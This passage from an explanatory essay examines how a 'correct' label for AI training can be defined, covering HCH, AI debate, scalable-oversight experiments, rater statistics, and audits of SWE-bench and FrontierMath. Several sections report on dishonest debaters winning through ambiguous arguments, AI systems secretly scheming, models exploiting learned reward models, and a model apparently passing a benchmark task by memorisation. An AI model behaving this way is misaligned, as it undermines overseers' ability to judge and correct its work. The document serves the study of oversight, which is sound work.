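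J is therefore an ordinary person, and C is unlimited help from copies of himself. The copies add thinking but no new facts. If Hugh believes that compound interest adds £50 every year, so do all his copies, and they will answer £1,500. If nobody has told him how close the colleague was to her father, no copy can find out.

HCH defines what Hugh would conclude with this help, but his conclusion could still be wrong. Christiano proposed HCH as a standard of judgement, not of truth. He hoped a practical system, such as a model trained to predict what a person would say after consulting the model, would stay true to that judgement, at least if the person was suitably prudent and wise. The basic description of HCH uses no words like "correct" or "better", so it avoids the risk of circularity in CEV. But requiring the person to be "prudent and wise" raises the same difficulty as asking for a tactful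 rater.

A commenter on the post, cousin_it, pointed out that HCH may not pick out a single verdict. If F(M) stands for the way Hugh answers questions when he has machine M, then HCH has to satisfy:

H = F(H)

More than one machine may satisfy the equation. If Hugh just passes the ten-year question on to the machine and repeats its answer, a machine that outputs £1,629 and one that outputs £1,500 both qualify. The commenter's more alarming example is an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. One way to avoid this is to limit the chain, so that the last copy of Hugh has no machine and must work out an answer himself. That gives a definite result, but somebody has to choose the limit.

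### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method with a real human judge. Two copies of a strong AI system argue for opposite answers, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The method works only if it is easier to win with the truth than with a lie.

In the interest example, one debater claims that the account earns £50 every year. The other replies that the balance at the start of the second year is £1,050, and 5% of that is £52.50. The judge can settle the dispute by checking this one line, without working through all ten years. Her verdict is evidence about the answer but doesn't make it correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei treated the judge's verdict the same way in their experiment, where AI debaters revealed a few pixels from pictures of handwritten digits to an AI judge. With six pixels, debate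 raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They could measure this because they already knew which digit each picture showed.

The theory behind debate includes an idealised judge. Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describe a procedure, M, that splits a hard question into a branching tree of smaller ones and puts the smallest to a human, H. Its overall verdict is M(H). There are too many questions for the person to answer them all, so the debaters follow only the branches they disagree about. Debate therefore uses fewer questions to estimate the verdict of a person who had answered everything, and it inherits any errors that person would make.

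UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* explicitly assumes that an AI's outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can tell at first what it is. For code, this could be whether it runs properly. For the condolence drafts, a team would first have to say what determines their quality, such as how the colleague reacts. The agenda also describes earlier experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or building long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

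### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

Debate could tolerate some human errors if they were random, because M could ask similar questions repeatedly. Systematic errors are harder to deal with. UK AISI's response is to treat the human as a noisy oracle, a source of answers that are sometimes wrong, and to assume a limit on how often this happens. If questions x come from a distribution μ, the assumption is:

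P(H answers x wrongly) ≤ ε

The revised debate doesn't require anyone to know which of the human's answers are wrong. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark for rejection a set of questions that make up at most a share ε of μ, and replace the human's answer to any of them. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on which answers are wrong. With debaters of unlimited ability, she can win if and only if some argument for her side holds up under every possible set of errors of that size.

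Bob's list would be far too long to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question as it comes up. The team can test Cliff on a sample from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many questions. However, Cliff must work out his whole strategy before the debate begins, which may be very hard.

The assumption also depends on which questions μ contains. Suppose people ordinarily ask a million different questions, all equally often, and ε is 1%. The human may then be wrong about 10,000 of them. If the debaters learn to ask only 10,000 unusual questions from that million, these could be exactly the ones she gets wrong. Her error rate in the debate would then be 100%, though it is 1% across all the questions people ordinarily ask. A team can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but it would still be assuming that people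 answer them well.

One commenter on the proposal had the opposite worry, that Bob's allowance might be too generous. Suppose the dispute over compound interest depends on twenty of the million questions. Bob can change 10,000 answers, so he can change all twenty, and Alice loses even though she is right. The team could instead measure errors only on questions that come up in disputes about interest. One per cent of twenty is less than one question, so Bob could change none of them. But the team would then have to be confident that people almost never make mistakes on these questions.

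The size of ε therefore matters, but another objection in the comments is that nobody can measure it, because many of the questions have no known true answers to compare with the human's. A reply in the same discussion is that teams with more expertise and time will sometimes get more accurate answers. If we also know μ, comparing the human's answers with such a team's gives us some information about ε.

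The reply is correct but limited. If ordinary judges disagree with an expert panel on 3% of a sample, and the panel is wrong on at most 1%, then the judges are wrong on at most 4%, because whenever they are wrong, either the panel disagrees with them or the panel is wrong too. But the 1% figure itself needs justification, and using a better panel to check this one would start the certification regress again. The comparison also would not reveal any mistake that the judges and the panel share.

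The reply's second suggestion is to increase ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work and then reduce it slightly. This sets ε by how much caution the team can apply while still getting useful work from the AI, not by how often people are wrong.

### Does help make a better judge?

All these proposals assume that giving a person more help improves her judgement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested some simple kinds of help in *Confirmation Bias*. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-answer questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about twenty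 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list didn't help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. They would have done about as well by accepting GPT-4's answer every time, since it was right on 75% of the questions. When GPT-4 was wrong, people's confidence in its answer still rose after they did their research, though by less than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

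An earlier experiment, which the longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*) describes in detail, came closer to debate. In it, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a weaker chatbot, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the chatbot alone. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, which is what debate is supposed to achieve. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and these participants' probability estimates were less accurate overall.

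In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the chatbot had got the question wrong beforehand. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself or pieced the right answer together from different replies.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for longer were less likely to be right. This suggests that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. For example, if a person knows 20% of the answers and the chatbot gets 75% of all questions right, including 75% of those she doesn't know, together they score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%, without her ever finding a mistake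 in its reasoning. If the chatbot already knows everything she knows, the same strategy scores 75%, no better than the chatbot alone.

The researchers could draw these conclusions because they knew the right answers independently of the participants' verdicts, although the experts who supplied or checked those answers could be wrong. An expert wrote the Lojban questions. For law and surgery, the researchers adapted existing specialist material with the help of experts, who also verified the answers.

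The experiments show that judges given twenty minutes and internet access, which would have seemed reasonable conditions, can become more confident in a mistake. Discovering this requires another way to identify the right answer. The experiments provide little evidence about longer debates, expert judges or questions with more than two answers, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. Both chatbots also date from 2023. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by simply reading a leading model's answer and argument.

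### When human judgement itself is the problem

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a case where there may be no expert to provide the answers. Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can judge some other fuzzy tasks well. For example, they are very good at telling whether a picture contains a bus, even though the criteria are hard to state.

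They argue that people's approval of such work doesn't show that it is correct. Training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. If reviewers always checked the first year's interest but never the second, a model could learn to calculate £50 correctly for the first year and go on adding £50 for the other nine. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, or use arguments that nobody can follow. In most sciences later results expose errors like these, but here the later result might be the release of a dangerous system.

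Even sound studies can together produce a bad assessment. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of failing to detect a scheming system. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the studies share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is false, the chance that all ten fail is at least 50%.

Breaking the work into smaller questions, as debate does, helps only if people can judge those questions more reliably than the original one. Someone would still have to decide, for instance, how far an experiment on one model applies to another. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and similar methods assume that one person can judge each small question correctly, although experts may disagree. They also think existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

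Human judgement can be "systematically flawed" only if there is something for it to get wrong. In a safety assessment there is, because the next system either is scheming or isn't, whatever any reviewer would conclude. Bowkis and colleagues compare the case with the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Experiments and a new theory, not a better panel of physicists, eventually showed that this belief was mistaken.

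Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks whose answers are already known. Researchers could give non-experts questions that experts find easy, or ask an AI to reproduce research that people completed after its training data ends. Either test would show whether a method helps people find answers that others have reached by different means. Researchers could not use either test on the two condolence drafts until somebody had said what would make people's judgement of them flawed.

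## Correctness as a statistical property of a group of raters

A team can name a real group of people, such as the adults in Britain who use its chatbot, and define the correct label as the one that most of them would give. The team then doesn't need an ideal judge, which is hard to describe and which nobody can consult. In the ideal-judge schema, J becomes this population and C becomes the ordinary conditions in which its members rate things. The team takes people as they are, so it doesn't have to decide whether recent grief improves a person's judgement of condolence letters. The content regress also stops early, since what people would choose is a fact about them that a survey can estimate.

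When members of a population disagree, the gap between two reward scores also has a finite target. It would have none for a single judge who always made the same choice. If 60% of the population prefers B, the target is 0.41. But five raters give a very imprecise estimate of that percentage. If three of them prefer B, a standard 95% confidence interval for the population share runs from about 15% to 95%, so the correct gap could be anywhere between about −1.8 and 2.9.

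### An average over repetitions

Psychologists have long used a similar idea to say what a test measures. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave classical test theory its standard form in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply the theory to labelling and start from its basic equation:

Y = μ + ε

Y is the result of one measurement, μ is the true value and ε is the error in that measurement. In their example, someone who watches three hours of television a day reports two hours in one survey and four in another.

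The theory defines reliability as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences in true values. Suppose raters grade many replies from 1 to 5, and their grades have a variance of 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from differences in the replies' true values and 0.6 from rater error. The reliability of a single grade is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. If raters' errors are independent, averaging five grades per reply reduces the error variance to 0.12 and raises the reliability to 0.9/1.02, or about 0.88.

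In the television example, the true value is how long someone actually watched. In test theory, a true score is the average result over endless repetitions of the same measurement, so it can differ from the true value. If the viewer always forgets the hour she watches while cooking, and her reports average two hours, then her true score is two hours even though she watched for longer. Errors around a true score cancel out by definition, so a mistake that recurs every time becomes part of the true score. If 60% of a population would choose £1,500 whenever anyone asked, then the true score for that answer is 60%.

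The definition still requires ideal repetitions, though not an ideal person. A rater must not remember her earlier answers, learn from them or get bored. Real raters do all of these things, so a true score is a claim about what would happen in conditions that never arise. Someone also has to decide what may vary between repetitions. If they include evenings when a rater is exhausted, her true score may differ from the one she would get on rested mornings only. These assumptions are still easier to accept than perfect tact or full information, because the rater keeps her own knowledge and values.

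The repetitions can actually be run when the rater is a language model, because a developer can ask it to grade the same reply a thousand times, starting afresh each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that such judges' ratings were inconsistent from one run to the next and, in the worst case, almost arbitrary. An average over many runs would be much more stable and would come close to the judge's true score for that reply and those instructions, even if the judge gave the £1,500 answer top marks in every run.

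### Working out whom to believe

A majority vote counts every rater equally, although some are better than others. In "Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm" (1979), Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weight them. Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. For each possible true label, a rater has a fixed probability of reporting each label, and raters make mistakes independently of one another. The label the model infers is called a latent label.

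Suppose three raters choose between answers A and B, which are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The first rater is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. The first rater chooses A and the others choose B.

- If A is correct, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144.
- If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036.

The odds are therefore four to one in favour of A, which gives A a probability of 0.8. The one good rater who chose A outweighs the two mediocre raters who chose B.

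A team can estimate these accuracies without knowing a single correct answer, because good raters agree with each other more often than poor ones do. Let a be a rater's accuracy and let d = 2a − 1, so that d is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Raters i and j then agree with probability:

(1 + d_i d_j) / 2

The three raters have d values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. A team that sees only these percentages can calculate that d₁d₂ = 0.16, d₁d₃ = 0.16 and d₂d₃ = 0.04. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ is 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is 0.9.

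With more raters and more labels, the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm does the same job. It starts with a guess at the true labels, perhaps the majority votes, and uses that guess to estimate each rater's accuracy. It then uses the accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

### The mirror solution

The square root of 0.64 is also −0.8. If d₁ is −0.8, the first rater is right only 10% of the time. The other two d values must then be −0.2, so those raters are right 40% of the time. We can now recalculate the chance of the same three votes:

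- If A is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036.
- If B is correct, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144.

The odds are now four to one in favour of B. Both solutions give these votes an overall probability of 0.09, and they also agree on the probability of every other pattern of votes, so more ratings would not help to choose between them. If one label is more common than the other, the mirror solution swaps their frequencies too. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity in behaviour, which looks the same if we reverse both what a person wants and how she acts on it.

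People who use the model normally rule out the mirror solution by assuming that raters do better than chance, which is surely true for most tasks. But doing better than chance means reporting the *correct* label more often than a coin would, so the assumption already relies on the idea of a correct label. Without the assumption, the votes sort the items into two groups but don't show which group has A as its correct label. A team could also rule out the mirror solution by including some questions it has already answered itself, but that too brings in a standard from outside the votes. The Dawid–Skene model can therefore be a good way to estimate the correct label, but it can't define what a correct label is.

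The assumption that raters make independent mistakes can also lead the model to the wrong answer. Suppose the five raters in the interest example compare answers to ten questions. Five questions are about a single year, for which simple and compound interest come to the same amount, and everyone chooses the right answer. The other five are about longer periods. Three raters choose the simple-interest figure every time, and two choose the compound-interest figure. Consider two explanations:

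- The three are always right, and the two are right half the time.
- The two are always right, and the three are right half the time.

The model treats a rater who is right half the time as a coin toss, so each of her answers has a probability of 1/2. The combined answers of two such raters have a probability of 1/4 on each question, and those of three have a probability of 1/8. The explanation that favours simple interest therefore fits twice as well on each question, and about a thousand times as well over all ten. The three raters share one misunderstanding, but the model treats their errors as independent. Assuming that raters do better than chance overall doesn't help, because both explanations meet that condition.

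*Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) objects that methods of this kind usually lack guarantees for later analysis or rely on strong, untestable assumptions. It discusses a 2022 study of how members of the US Congress have talked about immigrants. Coders classified 3,643 passages as pro-immigration, neutral or anti-immigration. Their agreement averaged about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used a statistical model to infer a "true" label for each passage, and trained a classifier that matched these labels about 65% of the time.

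Nakamura's method allows for coders' mistakes, provided that the mistakes don't depend on the passage or its true label. His test of this assumption requires a small number of labels from the researcher, so it too needs an outside standard. The method also assumes that each text has exactly one true label. That may be too strict, since coders could reasonably disagree about how to classify a speech that praises immigrant workers and asks for fewer visas.

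### One truth or one for each rater?

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the labels can't all be right. In one of her examples, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." A rater could take this as a yes or a no. She still counts slips of attention as errors, and she calls for more theoretical work on how to tell an error from a hard case.

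Chew and colleagues try to separate the two statistically. They first assume a single true label for each item and divide what affects a rating into four parts:

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

- μ_j is the true label of item j.
- β_j is the difficulty of the item. For instance, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk.
- ρ_i is a lasting tendency of rater i. Someone without medical knowledge may consistently reject a true claim about vitamin D.
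- σ_ijt is a slip on occasion t, as when a tired rater denies that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is.

For labels such as "true" and "false", the total determines how likely the rater is to give the correct label, rather than being the label itself.

They then allow each rater her own truth by replacing μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the difference between rater i's settled interpretation of the item and the shared one. Two people may have different thresholds for calling "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and each can be right by her own standard. A rater can also be wrong by her own standard, for example if she considers sarcasm offensive but keeps missing it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss."

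To test this framework, Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. This gives two ways to count errors, either as labels that differ from the consensus (the label that won the most approval in the second round) or as labels later rejected by the person who gave them.

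The results depended heavily on which kind of error was counted. When errors were departures from the consensus, items varied more than raters, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the scale of the statistical model. When errors were labels that raters later rejected themselves, raters varied more, with standard deviations of 0.05 for items and 1.19 for raters. For ambiguous items, the odds of a departure from the consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds that raters would reject their own labels were about a third lower. Raters seem to have been content with their own interpretation of an unclear sentence even when others read it differently.

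These results partly reflect how the researchers set up the analysis. They counted an item as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so such items would be expected to produce more departures from the consensus. The figure for slips comes from scoring the same label in two ways, called "trials", and not from asking people to label an item twice. One of the two scores takes into account whether the annotator later stood by her explanation. A mistake that all four annotators made and never noticed would not count as an error under either definition.

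### A test for shared truth

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one truth or many. It estimates what affects the chance that one annotator, acting as a judge, will accept a label that an annotator wrote. If most of the variation comes from the items, some items are simply hard for everyone, and a single truth is plausible. If most of it comes from particular annotators, or from pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's labels, the data fit individual truths better. The variances for VariErr were:

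| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the label | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the figures don't clearly support this. The pattern they set out in advance for individual truths has much larger variances for writers and for pairings than for items. Here those two variances add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the variance for items. Only the variance for judges is larger than the variance for items, and that may be because strict judges demand better explanations. The results look more like a mixture of the two patterns, which is what Chew and colleagues expect of most real tasks. With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are also very uncertain.

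Even a clear result would not show that a task has several truths. Chew and colleagues point out that annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, and that a group of experts may differ consistently from a group of novices. In the interest example, the three raters who prefer £1,500 would probably still accept their own group's labels two months later and reject those of the other two, who would likewise accept only their own. The test would then suggest that compound interest has individual truths, when three of the raters don't understand it. A team can only tell whether a stable difference between raters is a difference of interpretation or a mistake by looking at what the raters were asked.

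### Raters who would accept either answer

So far, each rater has had one answer in mind, but a rater may think that either condolence draft would be fine. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of asking her. In a forced choice, she must choose one option even if she considers both reasonable. In a response set, she gives every option she considers reasonable. In the paper, "rating indeterminacy" means that more than one rating is reasonable, either because the item lacks context or because nobody has defined a word like "toxic" precisely.

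A forced choice can hide what people think. Here are two imaginary populations that split in the same way over the drafts:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the plain draft | 20% | 40% |
| Accept only the warm draft | 10% | 60% |
| Accept either | 70% | 0% |
| Choose the warm draft if forced | 60% | 60% |
| Find the plain draft acceptable | 90% | 40% |
| Find the warm draft acceptable | 80% | 60% |

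In population 1, people who would accept either draft choose the warm one five times out of seven, perhaps because it seems to have taken more effort. The warm draft wins the vote in both populations, but in population 1 more people find the plain draft acceptable than the warm one. If the user mainly wants to avoid sending an unacceptable letter, the plain draft is the better choice for population 1.

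Guerdan and colleagues express the relationship as a product:

O = Fθ

Here θ lists the share of people with each response set, F contains the probability that people with a given set choose each option when forced to pick one, and O lists each option's resulting share of forced choices. In population 1, the warm draft's share is 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.70 × 5/7 = 0.60.

A team that collects only forced choices sees O and has to infer θ. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it can do so only if the task provides a separate option for every possible response set. Otherwise, infinitely many populations fit the same votes. As with the mirror solution, collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help, but here the team can solve the problem by changing the question. For the two drafts, it would be enough to add the option "both are acceptable" and tell raters to choose it whenever they think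 so.

### The cost of choosing judges by forced choice

The same ambiguity affects how developers choose automated judges, because they usually prefer the judge whose forced choices best match people's. Suppose a person and a language model both rate "toxic" and "harmless" as reasonable labels for a comment. If the person tends to pick "harmless" when forced to choose and the model tends to pick "toxic", the comparison records a disagreement even though their ratings are the same. Two judges can also make the same forced choice when one is certain and the other is very unsure.

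Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, measuring how well they decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges selected by their agreement with people's forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by comparing response sets. An earlier version of the paper describes a toxicity task in which the judge that ranked second from last on forced choices ranked first on response sets.

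The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on assumptions about the human raters. The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the raters' response sets. They varied the probability that someone who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, using a range of values from language models, whose response sets they could collect. When this probability was below about 20% to 30%, their measure did only slightly better than one that compares the full spread of people's forced choices with the judge's, instead of only the most common choices. The experiments show that forced choices can lead a developer to choose a poor judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

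They also found in simulations that an extra sample of 100 items with both kinds of rating was enough to estimate F and choose judges nearly as well as with complete response sets. A team could collect that many from its own raters fairly cheaply and learn whether the problem is large in its own data.

Response sets still don't determine which label to use. Suppose that 40% of raters would accept "toxic" for a comment. A website for children might block the comment, while a forum for political argument might leave it up. Guerdan and colleagues think that whoever uses the judge should make this decision. That seems right, since a rater who has to choose one label makes the decision for them without knowing how the label will be used. But then the label depends on the website's policy as well as the raters' answers, because the policy sets what percentage is enough.

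### Who belongs to the population?

All these methods require someone to choose a population first. Guerdan and colleagues mention several, including the users of a system in one region, women over 45 and licensed radiologists. Their mathematics works for any of these populations but doesn't determine which one is appropriate.

The reason for choosing a group of raters shows whether their answers define the correct label or are only evidence for it. A hospital would choose radiologists to label scans because they are better than other people at detecting tumours, so their majority answer is only evidence for the correct label. A company designing a product for women over 45 would ask those women whether it appeals to them, because the label is meant to record their reactions. A more expert group could not replace them.

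For the condolence drafts, the population could be the user's community, people who have recently lost a parent, or the colleague alone. Each is reasonable for a slightly different question. If the team chooses recently bereaved people because it thinks they are the best judges, it again needs a reason to think that grief improves their judgement, but it needs no such reason if it only wants to know which draft they would rather receive. So using a population avoids having to describe an ideal judge as long as the team chooses its members for who they are rather than for how often they are right.

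### Can a population be wrong?

A population of raters can't be wrong if a label means only that most of them would choose B, but it can be wrong if the label means that B is the more accurate answer. A team that defines "more accurate" as "what most of our population chooses" should therefore describe its reward model as predicting what people choose, not as measuring accuracy.

A population can even be wrong about itself. Suppose a team asks 1,000 people in the colleague's community whether most people there would find the warm draft intrusive, and 800 say yes. The team then asks whether they would find it intrusive if they received it themselves, and only 300 say yes. Most of them have misjudged their neighbours, perhaps because they hear only from people who dislike such letters. The label "most people here would find this intrusive" is therefore incorrect, even though a large majority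 of the population would give it.

Whether a letter is intrusive depends on how the population reacts to it, so the label has no correct answer apart from those reactions. A vote on the label collects only people's opinions about their reactions, which can differ from the reactions themselves. A team that wants its chatbot to avoid writing intrusive letters should therefore ask people how a letter would make them feel, not which label they would give it.

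## Correctness fixed by the facts or by a written rule

A whole population can be wrong about compound interest because the label "B gives the right sum" describes a sum of money, not the people who rate it. This suggests defining the label as correct if and only if B gives the right sum, which is simpler than any definition so far because it doesn't require a judge, good conditions or a choice of population. B gives £1,500 and the right sum is £1,629, so the label is incorrect.

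### The minimalist view of truth

In *Truth* (1990), the philosopher Paul Horwich argued that we can explain everything about truth using statements of one form, together with facts about other things:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

Horwich excludes only the instances that produce paradoxes, such as those about the statement "This statement is not true". His view, which he called minimalism, is that all truths have no underlying feature in common for philosophers to discover. Others had proposed such features, for example that truths correspond to the facts or that people could justify them under ideal conditions. On his view, we have the word "true" because it helps us generalise. Someone who trusts an answer key without having read it can't assert its 500 entries one by one, but she can say that they are all true.

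A team has to state what each label claims before anyone can judge whether the label is correct. "B gives the right sum" is already a claim, but "four out of five" isn't one until somebody says what a four means. Whether the label is correct then depends on what the claim is about, which for "most raters prefer B" is the raters' preferences.

Minimalism also works for labels that cause trouble for ideal-judge definitions. In a column headed "An ideal judge has reviewed this item", "yes" is correct if and only if an ideal judge has reviewed the item, so the correct entry in any real spreadsheet is "no". Similarly, a label saying there were twelve cakes on the tray can be correct even if nobody will ever know how many there were.

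Michael Dummett had objected to theories like this in his 1959 essay "Truth", where he compared truth with winning a game. You could teach someone which final positions in chess count as a win without telling him that players try to win. He could then sort the positions correctly, but he wouldn't understand what winning is. Horwich's statements likewise leave out the fact that people aim to say what is true.

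Horwich replied that we can explain the value of true beliefs by what happens when people act on them. Suppose the user needs £1,600 in ten years. If she believes answer B, she will cut her spending to save money she doesn't need. It is useful for her to believe that she will have £1,629 if she will in fact have £1,629, and the same is true of countless other beliefs. "True beliefs are useful" summarises these cases without adding a theory of truth. This seems enough to explain why a developer should want correct labels for questions about interest, but it is more doubtful that it explains why people value truth for its own sake.

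The condolence drafts show a more serious limitation of minimalism. "The plain draft is better" is correct if and only if the plain draft is better. This is indisputable, but it doesn't help a team work out what "better" means. A team could accept minimalism about "correct" and still hold that the better draft is the one an ideal judge would prefer. Minimalism explains truth in general without an ideal judge, but a team that needs one to explain "better" still has all the earlier problems.

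### Rewards from automatic checks

When the facts settle the right answer, a program can sometimes check a reply against them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks, rewarding a chatbot when its answer passes. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way in 2025, checking the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the known answers and running tests on the code it wrote. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this purpose because a model in training can find ways to exploit them.

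People still have to write the check, and they can get it wrong. Suppose a developer requests a compound-interest program and writes a test for it. If the test accepts only "1628.89", it will reject a program that correctly rounds to £1,629. If it covers only a one-year term, it will accept a program that uses simple interest, because both methods give £1,050 after one year. In training, the first test would penalise a correct answer and the second would reward the mistake in answer B.

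Both faults are common in published benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems taken from real projects. Each consists of a description of a bug and a set of tests, which usually come from the programmers who fixed it. A model is given the description and the code but not the tests, and it solves the problem only if its fix passes all of them. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

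OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions.
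- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, since the auditors picked problems that a strong model often failed. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. But these faults matter most for high-scoring models, because most of their remaining failures are on such problems. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. The model had apparently learned of it from the project's release notes. Passing that task showed that the model had memorised the original repair, not that it could work from the description.

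OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete repairs, which engineers identified as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Even mathematics benchmarks can contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and a script compares each submitted answer with a stored one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample found errors in about one in twenty. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems,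 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch thought most of the flags were right but waited for people to check them before publishing new scores.

The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The problem set had changed since 2024, so the two error rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the early reviewers missed many errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that the models all scored higher but kept similar rankings. We would expect higher scores if the old answer key had been wrong on problems that models answered correctly.

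### How the auditors knew

Under Hart's scorer's discretion, any repair that failed the tests would be wrong by definition. The auditors instead compared the tests with the descriptions, and anyone can confirm with a text search that one description doesn't contain "get_annotation". The auditors' verdict is evidence about the test but doesn't make it faulty, just as the three earlier experts' verdict didn't make it sound.

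Other cases require more judgement. The SWE-Bench Pro audit counts a description as inadequate if it omits a requirement that a reader could not reasonably infer. Programmers can often fill a gap by looking at nearby code and the project's conventions, so the auditors had to decide how much to expect them to infer. Two reviews covered the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, AI agents judged 200 to be broken, with a researcher making the final decision. In the other, groups of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI didn't declare either review right, and its figure of 30% lies between their results of 27.4% and 34.1%.

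What a reader could reasonably infer from a description seems to depend partly on what competent programmers would infer from it. A definition that mentions judges is therefore more plausible here than it is for an arithmetic sum. But the judges can be real programmers, and a team could find out what they infer by giving them the description and seeing what they build.

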